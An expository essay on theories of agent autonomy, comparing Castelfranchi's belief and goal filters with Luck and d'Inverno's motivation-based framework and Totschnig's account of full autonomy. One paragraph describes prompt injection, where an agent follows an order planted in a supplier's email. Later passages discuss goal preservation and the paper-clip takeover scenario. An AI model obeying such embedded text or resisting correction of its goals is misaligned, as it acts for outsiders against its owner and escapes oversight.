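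An agent's beliefs about its dependence also matter, because it acts on them. Suppose the workshop's lathe could make bolts cheaply, but the program has no record of the lathe. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that an agent doesn't really have a power it doesn't know about. Adding the lathe to the program's records would therefore give it a new power and some autonomy from the supplier, even though the workshop's equipment hasn't changed.

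### Two filters between a message and an action

Wooldridge and Jennings wrote only of "some kind of control", but Castelfranchi's 1995 paper specifies control over the agent's own beliefs and goals. Private memory is not enough for this, because a program can have it and still carry out the instructions in every incoming message.

Castelfranchi proposes a "double filter" against influence. Anyone who wants the agent to do something must first get information past a filter on its beliefs. Any goal that information suggests must then pass a filter on its goals. The paper's abstract lists the conditions for each filter, and his later writings help explain how they work.

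No outsider can place a goal in the agent directly, so an outsider who wants to change its goals must change the beliefs that support them. Castelfranchi (1996) argues in *Reasons* that a goal depends on beliefs from the moment it becomes active until the agent achieves it or gives up. Version D, for example, would adopt the goal of selling surplus stock when it came to believe there was a surplus, keep the goal while it believed someone might buy, and drop it on learning that nobody would.

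The filter on beliefs has three conditions: relevance, credibility and introspective competence. In the 2011 lecture, the relevance of information increases with the importance of the goal it bears on and with how necessary it is for that goal, so an agent's goals already influence which information it takes in. Credibility depends on evidence. In his 2012 commentary, Castelfranchi describes "autonomy in believing" as having sources of one's own, forming beliefs on the basis of arguments and evidence, and resisting wrong information. Introspective competence is presumably the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and goals. Without it, an agent couldn't notice that a new claim contradicted something it already believed.

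These conditions don't include promises or threats. Under what Castelfranchi calls the "Pascal law", nobody can change another agent's beliefs by offering rewards or threatening harm. The name must refer to Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A person may accept that argument and still not believe in God.

The filter on goals lets in another agent's goal only when adopting it serves a goal that the agent already has. Castelfranchi calls this "self-interested" adoption. He defines goal adoption itself as

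$$\text{Goal-adopt}(x, y, p) = \text{R-Goal}(x,\, p,\, \text{Bel}_x(\text{Goal}_y\, p)),$$

which means that $x$ has the goal $p$ relative to its belief that $y$ has the goal $p$. The word "relative" makes the adopted goal conditional. Agent $x$ wants $p$ because $y$ wants it, and only for as long as $x$ believes that $y$ does. Wanting the same thing as someone else by coincidence doesn't count.

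### A request and a threat

Version D is best for testing the filters because it has its own drives towards thrift and security of supply. Suppose a neighboring workshop asks D to add 200 bolts to its next order of 100, because the supplier takes 10 percent off orders of 300 or more.

1. D checks whether the message is relevant. It concerns the price of bolts, which bears on thrift. D would have ignored a message about the neighbor's holidays.
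2. D checks whether the message is credible. The supplier's price list confirms the discount, and the neighbor has no obvious reason to lie about needing bolts. D now believes that the neighbor wants 200 bolts and that a joint order would bring its own bill down from 50 to 45.
3. D checks whether getting the neighbor its bolts would serve a goal that D already has. Saving 5 serves thrift, so D adopts the neighbor's goal and orders 300.

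If the neighbor writes the next morning that it has found bolts elsewhere, D drops the adopted goal because it no longer holds the belief on which the goal was based. D would also drop the goal if the supplier withdrew the discount, since the goal would no longer serve thrift.

Now suppose the supplier, from whom D buys 300 worth of bolts a month, threatens to stop deliveries unless D buys 400 worth. The threat is relevant to security of supply, and D can look into whether it is credible. The supplier would lose a customer by carrying it out, so D may doubt it unless the supplier has dropped other customers in the same way. If D believes the threat, it compares the costs. D does better to refuse if another firm would supply the bolts for 350. If the only alternative costs 450, giving in is cheaper, and D adopts the goal of buying 400 worth. The threat then works by changing what D believes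 about the consequences of refusing.

Suppose the supplier goes further and demands that D believe its bolts are the strongest on the market. The threat gives D a reason to say so, and perhaps even to wish it believed so, but no evidence about how strong the bolts are. The same threat can therefore change D's goal without changing its belief, which is the asymmetry that the Pascal law describes.

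Pascal himself pointed out one of the law's limits. He advised the reader who couldn't believe to take holy water and have masses said, and expected belief to follow. Rewards can thus lead to belief indirectly, by changing conduct. If the supplier paid D to read only the favorable test reports, D might come to believe in the bolts because of the evidence it had read.

The law has to be designed into a program. A person apparently can't choose to believe something for money, but a programmer could easily write a program that changes its beliefs for money, for example by raising a supplier's quality score whenever the supplier grants a discount. This may be why Castelfranchi lists the law among the properties an architecture should have instead of taking it for granted.

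Today's agents built on language models have no firm boundary of this kind in their architecture. Such an agent receives its owner's instructions and the contents of a supplier's email in the same form, as text. If the email tells the agent to double its order, the agent should conclude only that someone wants it to. Sometimes it doubles the order, a failure that security researchers call prompt injection. The email has then set a goal directly, without the agent forming any belief about why doubling the order would be worthwhile. Developers train models to treat incoming text only as information, but learning the missing filter this way doesn't guarantee that it will always work.

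### Must a self-interested agent be selfish?

In Castelfranchi's account, an autonomous agent adopts others' goals only when doing so serves its own. He thinks this condition allows for altruism, because, as he says in the 2011 lecture, an agent can be self-motivated without being selfish. He distinguishes three kinds of goal adoption by the motive behind them.

- Terminal adoption is altruistic. The agent wants the other to succeed, and not for the sake of some further advantage to itself. Castelfranchi thinks this is rare.
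- Instrumental adoption is a means to the agent's private ends. His example is Adam Smith's butcher, who provides our dinner out of regard for his own interest.
- Cooperative adoption serves a goal that both agents share and that neither can reach without the other.

Castelfranchi distinguishes cooperative from instrumental adoption, although the agent benefits from both, because they give agents different reasons to keep their word. In an exchange, each party needs the other for a different goal. Once D has its bolts, it has a motive not to pay the supplier, unless it expects to order again. When two agents depend on each other for the same goal, an agent that cheats also defeats its own goal. For example, if two workshops share a leaking roof and can only afford the repair together, neither gets it repaired if one withholds its share.

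Terminal adoption fits the goal filter only if "self-interested" means "for a motive of the agent's own", whoever benefits. Castelfranchi's diagram of adoption puts the agent's motives at the top and labels them "selfish or other-regarding". If D had a standing wish for its neighbor to do well, getting the neighbor its bolts would serve a goal D already had, and so would pass the filter.

This reading allows an autonomous agent to be altruistic, but the filter now excludes much less. An agent whose only standing goal is to help whoever asks would accept every request, because every request serves that goal. It would satisfy the condition on goals but have hardly any autonomy from the people around it. Castelfranchi could reply that this agent still checks whether a request is genuine, and that it would stop helping if it lost its wish to help. Both points are correct, but they show that an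 agent's autonomy from others depends on which goals it has at least as much as on the filter.

Frasheri and colleagues simulated agents that decide whether to help one another according to a changeable willingness to assist. In one version, the decision also depends on how helpful the population and the agent asking have been. They tested a helpful agent among unhelpful ones, an unhelpful agent among helpful ones, and an equally divided population. In every case, given enough interactions, helpful agents could limit how much the unhelpful ones exploited them. This suggests that an agent can be generous and still protect itself, provided it has some way to refuse requests. It doesn't test Castelfranchi's double filter, which the simulated agents lack.

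### Can a lie pass both filters?

A lie that is relevant and credible passes the filter on beliefs. If the false belief makes some action look useful, the resulting goal passes the filter on goals too. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a summary of the book *Cognitive and Social Action* by Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi, accepts that agents can be wrong about their own interests or unaware of some of them, and that one agent can influence another to adopt a goal that is not in its own interest.

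Lies about dependence are especially effective. Suppose the supplier tells D that no other firm makes bolts with the right thread. If D believes this, it will put up with late deliveries and higher prices, although it could buy elsewhere. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe two such errors. An agent may underrate its own powers, or it may credit the other agent with a power that the other doesn't have. They argue that an unknown power is not really a power, so the first error reduces what the agent can actually do. An agent that wrongly believes it can't use the lathe has that power only potentially, and can't exercise it until it learns the truth.

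The filters ensure that others can influence the agent only through its own judgment, but they can't ensure that its judgment is good. Liars and honest advisers both influence the agent this way, and only the credibility check can tell them apart. That check is only as good as the agent's other sources of information. D will soon discover the supplier's lie if it can search several catalogs, but it may believe the lie for years if the supplier provides its only catalog. Independent sources, which Castelfranchi emphasizes in his 2012 commentary, are therefore the most useful protection on his list.

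Some influence bypasses the filters. Castelfranchi explicitly sets emotion aside in his model of how to change another agent's behavior by changing its beliefs. Elsewhere in the same lecture, he says that the value people attach to a goal does not always depend on beliefs, and that a felt need or an emotion can change it without any argument. A hungry shopper, for example, buys more food without having to learn anything new about it. Others, such as advertisers, can therefore change people's goals without changing their beliefs.

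A program like D has no appetite to exploit, but anyone who can edit its files can delete its drive towards thrift without persuading it of anything. The filters protect D from people who have to send it messages, such as suppliers and neighbors, but not from its developer. Castelfranchi's definition at least lets us describe D precisely as autonomous from the supplier, but not from the developer, with regard to its own motives.

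### Why should dependence limit autonomy?

After describing these protections, Castelfranchi ends the 1995 paper by arguing that dependence and power relations should limit an agent's autonomy. This follows fairly directly from the conditions on goals. If an agent adopts another's goal only when doing so serves a goal of its own, then other agents need some way to make their goals worth adopting. An altruistic agent may adopt them because it wants to help, but altruism is rare. Usually, the others must have something the agent needs. D helped its neighbor because a discount required a bigger order than D could use. An agent that needed nothing from others and had no wish to help them would have no reason to do anything for them.

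Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore call objective dependence the reason for society. *Founding Autonomy* adds that belonging to a group limits an agent's autonomy but can also increase it by providing powers and resources the agent lacked. For example, a workshop that joins a buying cooperative gives up its free choice of supplier but gets low prices that no single supplier can take away.

Limits of this sort can become domination. A sole supplier of something essential can dictate terms, and D's filters will let them through because accepting them is better for D than having no bolts. Falcone and Castelfranchi's measure of an agent's potential for negotiation helps to show when this is likely. It counts the agents that can supply what the agent needs and also need something from it, and weights each one by how able both sides are to do their parts. D scores high when several competent suppliers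 want its business and low when the only firm that makes its bolts doesn't need another customer. The measure shows how strong an agent's position is, but someone still has to judge how much dependence is too much.

The argument is awkward for the owner of an artificial agent, who might sensibly want less than full motivational autonomy in a program that buys bolts. Suppose that D, which has its own drives, keeps the shelf full for its owner only because she pays for its account. This is instrumental adoption, and on Castelfranchi's analysis of exchange it lasts only as long as D needs her. If D's trade in surplus bolts began to cover its costs, D would no longer have a reason to keep her shelf full. Version B doesn't raise this worry, because she wrote the goal of a full shelf into the program, and B keeps that goal whether or not it needs her.

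## Must an autonomous agent generate its own goals? Luck and d'Inverno's account

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines an autonomous agent as one with motivations, which are standing desires or preferences that can give rise to goals. Only version D of the four bolt programs fits this definition, because it has drives towards thrift and security of supply. The definition resembles Castelfranchi's motivational autonomy, except that it treats autonomy as absolute.

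### From entities to autonomous agents

The 1995 paper treats everything as an object, counts some objects as agents, and counts some agents as autonomous. Its authors later added a still broader class, entities, and named the scheme SMART, for Structured and Modular Agents and Relationship Types. They wrote it in Z, a notation for specifying software precisely, but a few sets are enough to explain it. Every entity $x$ has four of them:

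- $A_x$ contains its attributes, which are features that someone could perceive, such as being white or made of china.
- $C_x$ contains its capabilities, which are the actions it can perform. Luck and d'Inverno count holding liquid as an action.
- $G_x$ contains its goals.
- $M_x$ contains its motivations.

Some of these sets may be empty, and the symbol $\emptyset$ stands for an empty set. In the version that d'Inverno and Luck set out in *Development and Application of a Formal Agent Framework*, the classes are

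$$\text{Entities} = \{x : A_x \neq \emptyset\}$$

$$\text{Objects} = \{x \in \text{Entities} : C_x \neq \emptyset\}$$

$$\text{Agents} = \{x \in \text{Objects} : G_x \neq \emptyset\}$$

$$\text{Autonomous agents} = \{x \in \text{Agents} : M_x \neq \emptyset\}$$

Each class is a subset of the one before it, with one added requirement. An entity needs only a feature, an object must also be able to do something, an agent must also have a goal, and an autonomous agent must also have a motivation. An object with no goals is a "neutral object", and an agent with no motivations is a "server agent".

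In Luck and d'Inverno's account, an unused coffee cup is a neutral object. It becomes someone's agent when that person uses it to store coffee, or turns it upside down on a pile of papers to hold them down. The cup then satisfies a goal, though Luck and d'Inverno don't claim that it has one in any psychological sense. Their use of "agent" is therefore much wider than the usual one, since it covers anything that serves a goal, whether or not the thing acts towards that goal itself.

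Their other main example is a robot in a car factory, which can belong to any of the classes. Without a power supply, it can only prop things up or weigh them down, so it is an object. With power but no goal, it could only move at random and would still be an object, unless somebody found its movements entertaining and so gave it a purpose. Once it fits tires to cars, it is an agent, even if the goal is only implicit in its design. It becomes autonomous if it also generates goals from its own motivations, such as achievement, hunger and self-preservation.

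Luck and d'Inverno compare a cup with the robot in *A Conceptual Framework for Agent Definition and Development*. The table follows their entries for the cup and the robot and adds two of the bolt programs.

| | Cup of tea | Tire-fitting robot | Version B | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Support, store | Lift, carry, hold | Compare prices, order | Compare prices, order, sell |
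| Goals | Store tea | Fit tires, recharge | Never run out, spend under 500 | Buy bolts, sell surplus |
| Motivations | None | Achievement, hunger | None | Thrift, security of supply |
| Class | Server agent | Autonomous agent | Server agent | Autonomous agent |

Versions A and C are server agents too, so the boundary of autonomy falls between C and D. B's freedom to choose a supplier and C's ability to learn don't make them autonomous. Luck and d'Inverno can still distinguish these programs because they define further types of agent, such as agents with a memory and agents that plan, but they don't treat memory or planning as autonomy.

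Oddly, the definitions require an autonomous agent to have a goal as well as a motivation. If D had finished all its buying and selling and was idle, its goal set would be empty, and the definitions would class it with an unused cup. Luck and d'Inverno noticed this and suggested giving such an agent a "null goal" during idle periods.

### Where does the first goal come from?

In Luck and d'Inverno's account, a cup becomes an agent when it serves somebody's goal. If that person were an agent only because they served another agent's goal, that other agent would have to serve yet another's, and so on forever. Luck and d'Inverno stop this regress by requiring that some agents generate their own goals.

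Suppose the workshop's owner wants a full shelf and gives that goal to version B, which uses an email program to place an order. The email program serves B, and B serves the owner, but the owner wants a full shelf for reasons of her own. d'Inverno and Luck call such a series an engagement chain and represent it as a goal, the autonomous agent that generated the goal, and a sequence of one or more server agents, each of which uses the next. Every agent in the chain must have the goal, and no agent may appear twice, which rules out a loop in which two programs each got the goal from the other.

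The regress argument shows that goals have to originate somewhere, but they can originate with a person. Version B could buy bolts for twenty years as a server agent because its owner supplies the original goal. So the argument gives no reason to think that a useful artificial agent must generate its own goals.

The argument also doesn't show that original goals must come from motivations. A program might pick a goal at random from a list, and that particular goal would then come from neither another agent nor a desire. Motivation is a separate assumption, which Luck and d'Inverno base on work in psychology. In the formal version, they don't derive the conclusion that an autonomous agent comes first, because they define a chain as starting with one.

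The requirement that everyone in a chain have the same goal also fits delegation poorly. The owner told B to keep the shelf full, but she may never have thought about emailing a particular firm on a Tuesday. B produced that goal, although it has no motivations. Luck and d'Inverno can say that B's goal is derivative, because B worked it out as a step towards an end it already had. Motivations, by contrast, are "non-derivative", and only an agent with motivations can acquire new ends. This distinction supports their account better than the regress does.

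### Why greed is a motivation and robbing a bank is a goal

A goal describes a state of the world, so an observer could in principle check whether the agent has reached it. For example, a robber can tell when he has the bank's money. A motivation such as greed doesn't describe a state of this kind, but it may lead someone to adopt the goal of robbing a bank, if his other motivations permit, and it would then be his reason for the robbery. Similarly, D's thrift is a motivation, while selling 300 surplus bolts is a goal.

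Motivations also influence how an agent pursues a goal it already has. In *Creativity through Autonomy and Interaction*, d'Inverno and Luck (2012) give the example of a person who wants to cross a river. Normally she looks for a bridge or a boat, but if a wild animal is chasing her, she swims. They see a similar contrast in the race to discover the structure of DNA. Francis Crick and James Watson wanted to be first and tried quick guesses at a model, while Rosalind Franklin worked carefully through her experimental data. As d'Inverno and Luck concede, nobody can know the scientists' real motivations, but the example shows why a goal alone doesn't predict behavior. D might pay for express delivery of 200 bolts if it wanted them for security of supply, but it would wait if it wanted them because they were cheap.

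The distinction between motivations and goals is less sharp than the bank robbery example suggests. Luck and d'Inverno admit in a footnote that it depends on how much detail the model of the world includes. If the model can represent "having more money than anyone else" as a feature of the environment, greed could be written as a goal. They object that so much detail is unnatural, and that dropping motivations would hide an important distinction and bring back the regress.

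This admission is hard to reconcile with Luck and d'Inverno's claim that autonomy is absolute and does not vary with context. If a modeler can redescribe D's thrift as the goal of having the lowest possible bill, and do the same with its other drive, then D has no motivations left and is no longer autonomous, although nobody has altered the program. Covrigaru and Lindsay could accept this result because they hold that autonomy belongs to a description of a system, but it is much harder to accept for someone who thinks autonomy either exists or doesn't.

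### How motivations compete

Luck and colleagues represent each motivation by a triple $\langle m, v, b \rangle$, where $m$ is the kind of motivation, $v$ is its numerical strength, and $b$ is true if the strength is fixed and false if it can change. They suggest two simple ways to decide which motivations the agent acts on. It can act on the strongest one, or only on those whose strength exceeds a threshold.

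The following numbers for the tire-fitting robot are purely illustrative. At the start of a shift its motivations are

$$\langle \text{achievement}, 0.6, \text{true} \rangle, \quad \langle \text{hunger}, 0.2, \text{false} \rangle, \quad \langle \text{self-preservation}, 0.1, \text{false} \rangle.$$

Achievement, which makes the robot fit tires, stays at 0.6. Hunger rises as the battery runs down and is $0.2 + 0.1t$ after $t$ hours. Self-preservation rises as the motors heat up and is $0.1 + 0.05t$. The table shows what happens if the robot never reaches a charger.

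| Hour | Achievement | Hunger | Self-preservation | Strongest motivation favors | Above a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Fitting tires | Achievement |
| 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.275 | Fitting tires | Achievement, hunger |
| 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.325 | Recharging | Achievement, hunger |
| 8.5 | 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.525 | Recharging | All three |

If the strongest motivation determines the goal, the robot fits tires until hunger exceeds achievement, which happens just after hour 4, when $0.2 + 0.1t > 0.6$. The robot then replaces the goal of fitting tires with that of recharging. Suppose recharging takes no time, returns hunger to 0.2 and doesn't cool the motors. The robot will then recharge again just after hour 8. Just after hour 10, self-preservation will pass 0.6 while hunger is only 0.4, so the robot will stop to cool down.

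In reality, recharging takes time. After a minute on the charger, the robot's hunger would fall back below 0.6, and it would return to the tires with a nearly empty battery. A designer can avoid this by having the robot finish what it starts. In d'Inverno and Luck's model, goals persist until the agent explicitly drops them, so the robot could stay on the charger even after hunger was no longer its strongest motivation.

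With a threshold of 0.5, achievement is strong enough to cause action from the start, and hunger becomes strong enough just after hour 3. If the robot can charge while it works, it does both from then on. If it can't, the designer needs another rule for choosing between them. Acting on the stronger motivation would again delay recharging until after hour 4, while acting on the one that crossed the threshold most recently would start it an hour earlier. With a threshold of 0.7, the robot would never fit a tire, because achievement never gets that high.

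The triples also make it easy to redescribe version A as an autonomous agent. We can give A a "bolt hunger" with a strength of 20 minus the number of bolts on the shelf. Whenever the strength is above zero, A adopts its only known goal, ordering 100 bolts. A behaves exactly as before, but it now has a motivation from which it generates a goal.

Luck and d'Inverno could object that bolt hunger is really the goal of having at least 20 bolts. But they define the robot's hunger in terms of maintaining its power level, and a battery above 20 percent is as much a state of the world as a shelf with 20 bolts. A better reply is that A has only one drive, tied to one goal, whereas the robot has to weigh three drives whose strengths change. The robot's autonomy would then lie in how its motivations interact, which is close to Covrigaru and Lindsay's requirement of several top-level goals. It would also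 be a matter of degree, since agents can differ in how many motivations they have and how complicated the interactions are.

### Choosing goals from a library

In *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (1995), Luck and d'Inverno give every autonomous agent a store of known goals, which they later called a goal library. The agent's motivations don't specify which of these goals to adopt, so it works out how much each possible set of goals would contribute to its motivations and adopts the set that would contribute most.

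Let $L$ be the library, $M$ the agent's motivations and $G$ its current goals. The function $e(M, G, S)$ gives a number for the effect on its motivations of achieving the set of goals $S$ as well. The agent looks for a set $S^*$ in the library such that

$$e(M, G, S^*) \geq e(M, G, S) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq L,$$

and its new goals are then $G \cup S^*$, the old ones together with the chosen ones. The agent compares sets because goals can help or hinder one another. Suppose D's library has three goals in it, and that selling surplus stock would score 2, finding a second supplier would score 2, and doubling the reserve of bolts would score 3. Judged one at a time, doubling the reserve is the best choice. But selling stock is less risky with a second supplier available, so those two goals together might score 5. Doubling the reserve and finding a second supplier might score only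 4, because each makes the other less necessary, and D can't sensibly sell its stock while doubling it. D should therefore sell surplus stock and find a second supplier.

Later versions of the model also let an agent drop a goal when doing so would serve its motivations better, and d'Inverno and Luck make the score depend on what the agent currently perceives. The model still does not specify how to find the best set of goals. A library of 20 goals contains more than a million possible sets, and each additional goal doubles that number. In *From SMART to Agent Systems Development*, Ashri, Luck and d'Inverno acknowledge that SMART describes agents but does not address their construction or control.

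An agent generates a goal by retrieving it from the library of goals it already knows, so D can decide to sell surplus stock only if that goal is in its library, where someone may have put it. d'Inverno and Luck mention that an agent might discover new goals by analogy with old ones, but they leave that to future work. Until an agent can do that, it generates goals only by selecting them for its own reasons. B cannot do this, but most readers would expect the phrase "generate its own goals" to mean more than selection.

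### Getting help from a cup, a busy agent and a colleague

An agent that can't reach a goal alone needs something else to adopt the goal. How the agent gets it to do so depends on what that other thing is. Luck and colleagues describe three cases, using examples from their own offices.

The easiest case is a neutral object. If nobody is using the cup, Steve can pour tea into it without consulting anyone, and by doing so he creates an agent with the goal of storing his tea.

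If the cup is already holding down Steve's papers, Mark has to take account of Steve. He could awkwardly drink from the cup without moving it, ask Steve to release it, or take it and pour in his tea, at the risk of a quarrel. A neighbor who wants version B to buy her some bolts has the same options. She could add an order that doesn't interfere with the owner's, ask the owner to lend her the program, or log in and replace the owner's instructions. The program has no choice in any of these cases, so d'Inverno and Luck call this kind of goal adoption obligatory.

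An autonomous agent adopts another's goals voluntarily. If Michael asks Steve to help him write a paper, Steve may refuse, and he will agree only if helping serves his own motivations. D'Inverno and Luck therefore treat adopting another's goal as a form of goal generation, because in both cases the agent takes on a goal for its effect on its own motivations. They reserve the word "cooperation" for agents that could have refused. A user can cooperate with a secretary, who can stop helping at any point, but not with a computer terminal.

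Their formal rule for voluntary adoption is stricter than this suggests. The goals an agent adopts must have at least as great an effect on its motivations as any other set of goals in its library. Taken literally, this would stop D from joining a neighbor's order to save 5 if D knew of any better goal to adopt, even if it had time for both. The accompanying text requires only some advantage, which is more sensible.

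A refusal doesn't prove that an agent is autonomous. Version B will turn down a purchase that would take it over 500 a month, but only because the purchase conflicts with a goal its owner gave it. Likewise, when a language model declines a dangerous request, we can't tell from the refusal alone whether anything like a motivation is behind it. Luck and d'Inverno describe an autonomous agent as a non-autonomous one that is continually re-created. A server agent keeps the same goals for as long as it exists, so each time D changes its goals, it in effect becomes a different server agent. While D's goals stay the same, an observer may be unable to tell it from a program like B.

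Others can still use an autonomous agent as an object. Luck and colleagues imagine that Steve knocks Mark unconscious and uses him as a hat stand. Mark then serves the goal of holding hats, although he never agreed to it.

### Does it help to call a cup an agent?

Luck and d'Inverno concede that the cup is a counter-intuitive example. They also cite Michael Wooldridge's warning that "agent" will become an empty word if people attach it to everything, so only systems that merit the label should get it. Their own definition could be criticized for applying the word too broadly, since it covers rocks used to hammer in tent pegs.

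Their best defense is the example of a waiter who sees a half-full cup of tea on a café table. If he thinks the customer has finished, he treats the cup as an object and takes it away. If he thinks she is still drinking, he should leave it. d'Inverno and Luck argue that the waiter needs to know how the cup relates to the drinker, and that calling the cup her agent records this relationship. Similarly, before a program uses a printer, a file or version B, it has to check whether someone else is already using it and for what.

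The relationship between an object and its user is worth recording, but "in use" would describe it just as well as "agent". A cup becomes an agent when someone pours in tea because that person now has a purpose for it, not because the cup itself has changed. Calling something an agent in this sense therefore tells us about its user and very little about the thing itself. The label doesn't distinguish version B from the shelf that holds the bolts, because both serve the owner's goals and neither has motivations.

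This definition of "agent" still excludes some things, such as a cup that nobody is using. But knowing that a program meets it doesn't help us understand how the program works, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether a program is an agent. The wide definition is useful for tracking who is using what in a shared system, but for most other purposes "server agent" is a misleading name for a tool.

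### The strong and weak views of autonomy

Luck and colleagues call their own position the strong view of autonomy, and they call the idea that autonomy is independence the weak view. An example of the weak view is Barber and Martin's account, which measures autonomy by an agent's share in making a decision.

Luck and colleagues reject the weak view because an agent can need others' help and still be autonomous, like a householder who calls a plumber. An agent may even decide to put itself under another's authority, as people do when they defer to an expert. They think an artificial agent should do the same when it knows little about a subject. A patient who follows her doctor's orders has less control over her treatment, but she chose to follow them because she wants to get well.

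This shows that generating a goal is different from being able to achieve it alone, but not that only the first should be called autonomy. Castelfranchi would say that D is autonomous from its supplier in choosing its goals but depends on it for bolts, which describes the situation more fully than either view does alone. The patient's case is also less clear if she can't change her mind. Someone who joins the army for five years generated the goal of enlisting, but for most of that time she can't act on a new goal of leaving. She would probably disagree with the strong view, which implies that she is as autonomous as ever.

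The strong view makes autonomy all-or-nothing because its definition depends on whether an agent's set of motivations is empty. Luck and colleagues acknowledge in passing that they are ignoring "possibilities of degrees of goal generation". Such degrees do seem to exist. A version of D with two drives and a library of three goals can generate far fewer goals than one with ten drives and a library of three thousand, yet under the strong view both are simply autonomous.

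Luck and d'Inverno accept independence as a practical approximation of autonomy, but it can be a poor guide to autonomy in the strong sense. If its owner let version B spend more without asking, B would be more independent of her but no closer to having motivations. D became more dependent on others by forming a goal of its own.

Luck and colleagues don't recommend strong autonomy for every system. They say that many problems suited to agents don't require it, and that it could be very dangerous in the control of tanks or missiles. A weapon that generated its own goals might select a target that no commander had chosen. Independence can also make a weapon dangerous. If nobody can recall a missile after launch, its operators can't correct a mistake, even if the missile has only the goal they gave it. Removing the ability to generate goals would not solve that problem, so a cautious designer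 would have to consider both kinds of autonomy.

An owner who wants a program like D can't control it by giving it goals, as she would with B. On the strong view, no one can control an agent's autonomy from outside, by definition, because a goal someone else inserts isn't one the agent generated. Luck and colleagues suggest designing the agent's motivations to keep its behavior within acceptable limits. D's programmer might add a drive to keep promises to the owner, with a fixed strength greater than thrift can ever reach. D would then keep filling her shelf even when selling the bolts would pay better. This approach relies more on D's judgment, because D has to recognize when a sale would break a promise. Luck and colleagues also suggest that future work might find ways to coerce an agent into particular decisions, perhaps through some equivalent of drugs or hypnosis.

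## Whose goals are they if a designer built the motives?

Luck and colleagues suggest controlling a program like D by designing its motivations well. But if a designer can choose those motivations, the goals that D generates may not really be its own. This objection has three premises.

1. The designer chose D's motivations, thrift and security of supply.
2. D's motivations determine its goals.
3. If someone chose whatever determines a goal, the goal is really theirs.

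It follows that D's goals are the designer's, and that D is only a roundabout version of B.

The second premise is too strong. D decides to sell surplus stock partly because it is thrifty and partly because there is a surplus and a buyer for it. The same drives would produce other goals in another workshop. A defender of the argument can reply that the designer also wrote the rule that turns drives and circumstances into goals, so she settled what D would want in every situation, even those she never thought about. But this reply makes the third premise harder to believe. If the designer is annoyed to find that D has sold the spare bolts, it would be odd to tell her that selling them was her own goal.

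### The parallel with evolution and upbringing

People didn't choose their first motives either. Evolution gave them hunger and a liking for company, and their parents and teachers added more. A woman whose parents taught her thrift buys the cheaper bolts because she wants to save money, and few people would say the goal is really her parents'. If the third premise were true, that goal would belong to her parents, and the goals of D's designer would belong to whoever shaped the designer. An outside origin is therefore not enough to make a goal someone else's.

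D still differs from the thrifty woman. Evolution has no intentions, so it can't be a rival owner of her goals. Her parents had intentions, but they had to work with the temperament she was born with, and friends and books also influenced her. If she comes to reject thrift, her parents can't undo that. D's designer, by contrast, can pick drives for the goals they will produce, discard any version that develops other goals, and change the drives again later.

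Suppose two copies of D have identical files. A programmer wrote the first copy's drives so that it would sell surplus stock, while a disk error happened to produce the same drives in the second. If only the second copy's goals are its own, nobody could tell by examining the programs. Luck and d'Inverno's definition treats the copies alike because it depends only on whether an agent has motivations now. That seems right if we want to know what the copies will do.

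Whether someone can still rewrite the drives matters more than whether someone designed them. The programmer might have lost access to the copy she designed, while a stranger has full access to the accidental one. The accidental copy's motives would then be less secure, although nobody designed them. So the objection fails as an argument about origins, but it raises the issue of continuing control, which most developers have over their programs and no parent has over a grown child.

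### Could an agent change its final goals?

One reply to the objection is to define autonomy more strictly, so that D does not qualify. *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) uses "full autonomy" for the ability to decide one's own final goal, the goal an agent pursues for its own sake and uses to judge its other goals. D lacks this ability because nothing it learns can alter its drives. Totschnig argues that a future AI could have it.

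Totschnig's opponents, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, hold that a rational agent would keep whatever final goal it started with. Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument. The agent judges every possible action by its current final goal, and changing that goal is itself an action. An agent that wants above all to save money can predict that it would save less if it stopped wanting to, so it rejects the change. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI whose goal is to make paper clips becomes far more capable than any person and converts the whole universe into paper clips.

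Totschnig considers two quick replies to his opponents and finds both inconclusive. The first is that people do change their ultimate goals, as when someone gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family. His opponents answer that evolution left people with a jumble of motives, so they never had a truly final goal to change. The second is that an intelligent agent reconsiders its goals, but the opponents answer that this may be true only of human intelligence.

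Totschnig's main objection is that an agent's goals are not separate from its beliefs about the world, partly because what a goal means depends on those beliefs. He borrows an example from the philosopher Petersen, who asks whether an object shaped like a paper clip still counts as one when its maker has used up all the paper and all the people who could clip it. A superintelligent agent might conclude that it doesn't, and stop making them. A more precise definition would not solve this problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. For example, nobody today could carry out an instruction to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials gave off.

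Totschnig also argues that an agent's beliefs affect whether it considers a goal valid. An AI with a general understanding of the world would know that goals need a value to justify them, so it would look for the value behind the goal it was given. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the will of the individual. Totschnig thinks that on any of these views we should expect the AI to change its original goal.

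The argument about meaning shows that a designer may be unable to predict what a learning agent will do, but this is weaker evidence of autonomy. If D discovers that a certain screw does the same job as a bolt and starts buying screws, it has understood its goal better but has not chosen a new one. Totschnig counts reinterpretation as full autonomy "for all practical purposes", mostly because we can't foresee the result, but the random version of A showed that unpredictability alone is a poor reason to call something autonomous.

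The argument about validity is more relevant, but it assumes that an agent that understands justification will also care about it. Many people know they like sugar because a taste for it helped their ancestors survive, and they still like it. An AI might likewise understand why people find its goal pointless, yet have no motive to give it up. If it does care about justification, it will judge the goal by values it already recognizes, and its designer may have supplied those too.

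The finality argument doesn't rule out full autonomy either. It shows at most that a rational agent would not want to change its final goal, whereas Totschnig defined autonomy as an ability. A woman who could abandon her principles but never does is still autonomous. The argument also applies only to an agent that has a definite final goal, and it isn't obvious that every capable AI must have one.

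### Having something at stake

Another group of accounts comes from the study of living systems. In the 1970s the biologists Maturana and Varela described a cell as a network of processes that keeps producing its own parts and so stays distinct from its surroundings. They called this autopoiesis, or self-production. Tomczyk (2024) explains in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that Varela then generalized the idea into a notion of autonomy that could also cover non-biological systems.

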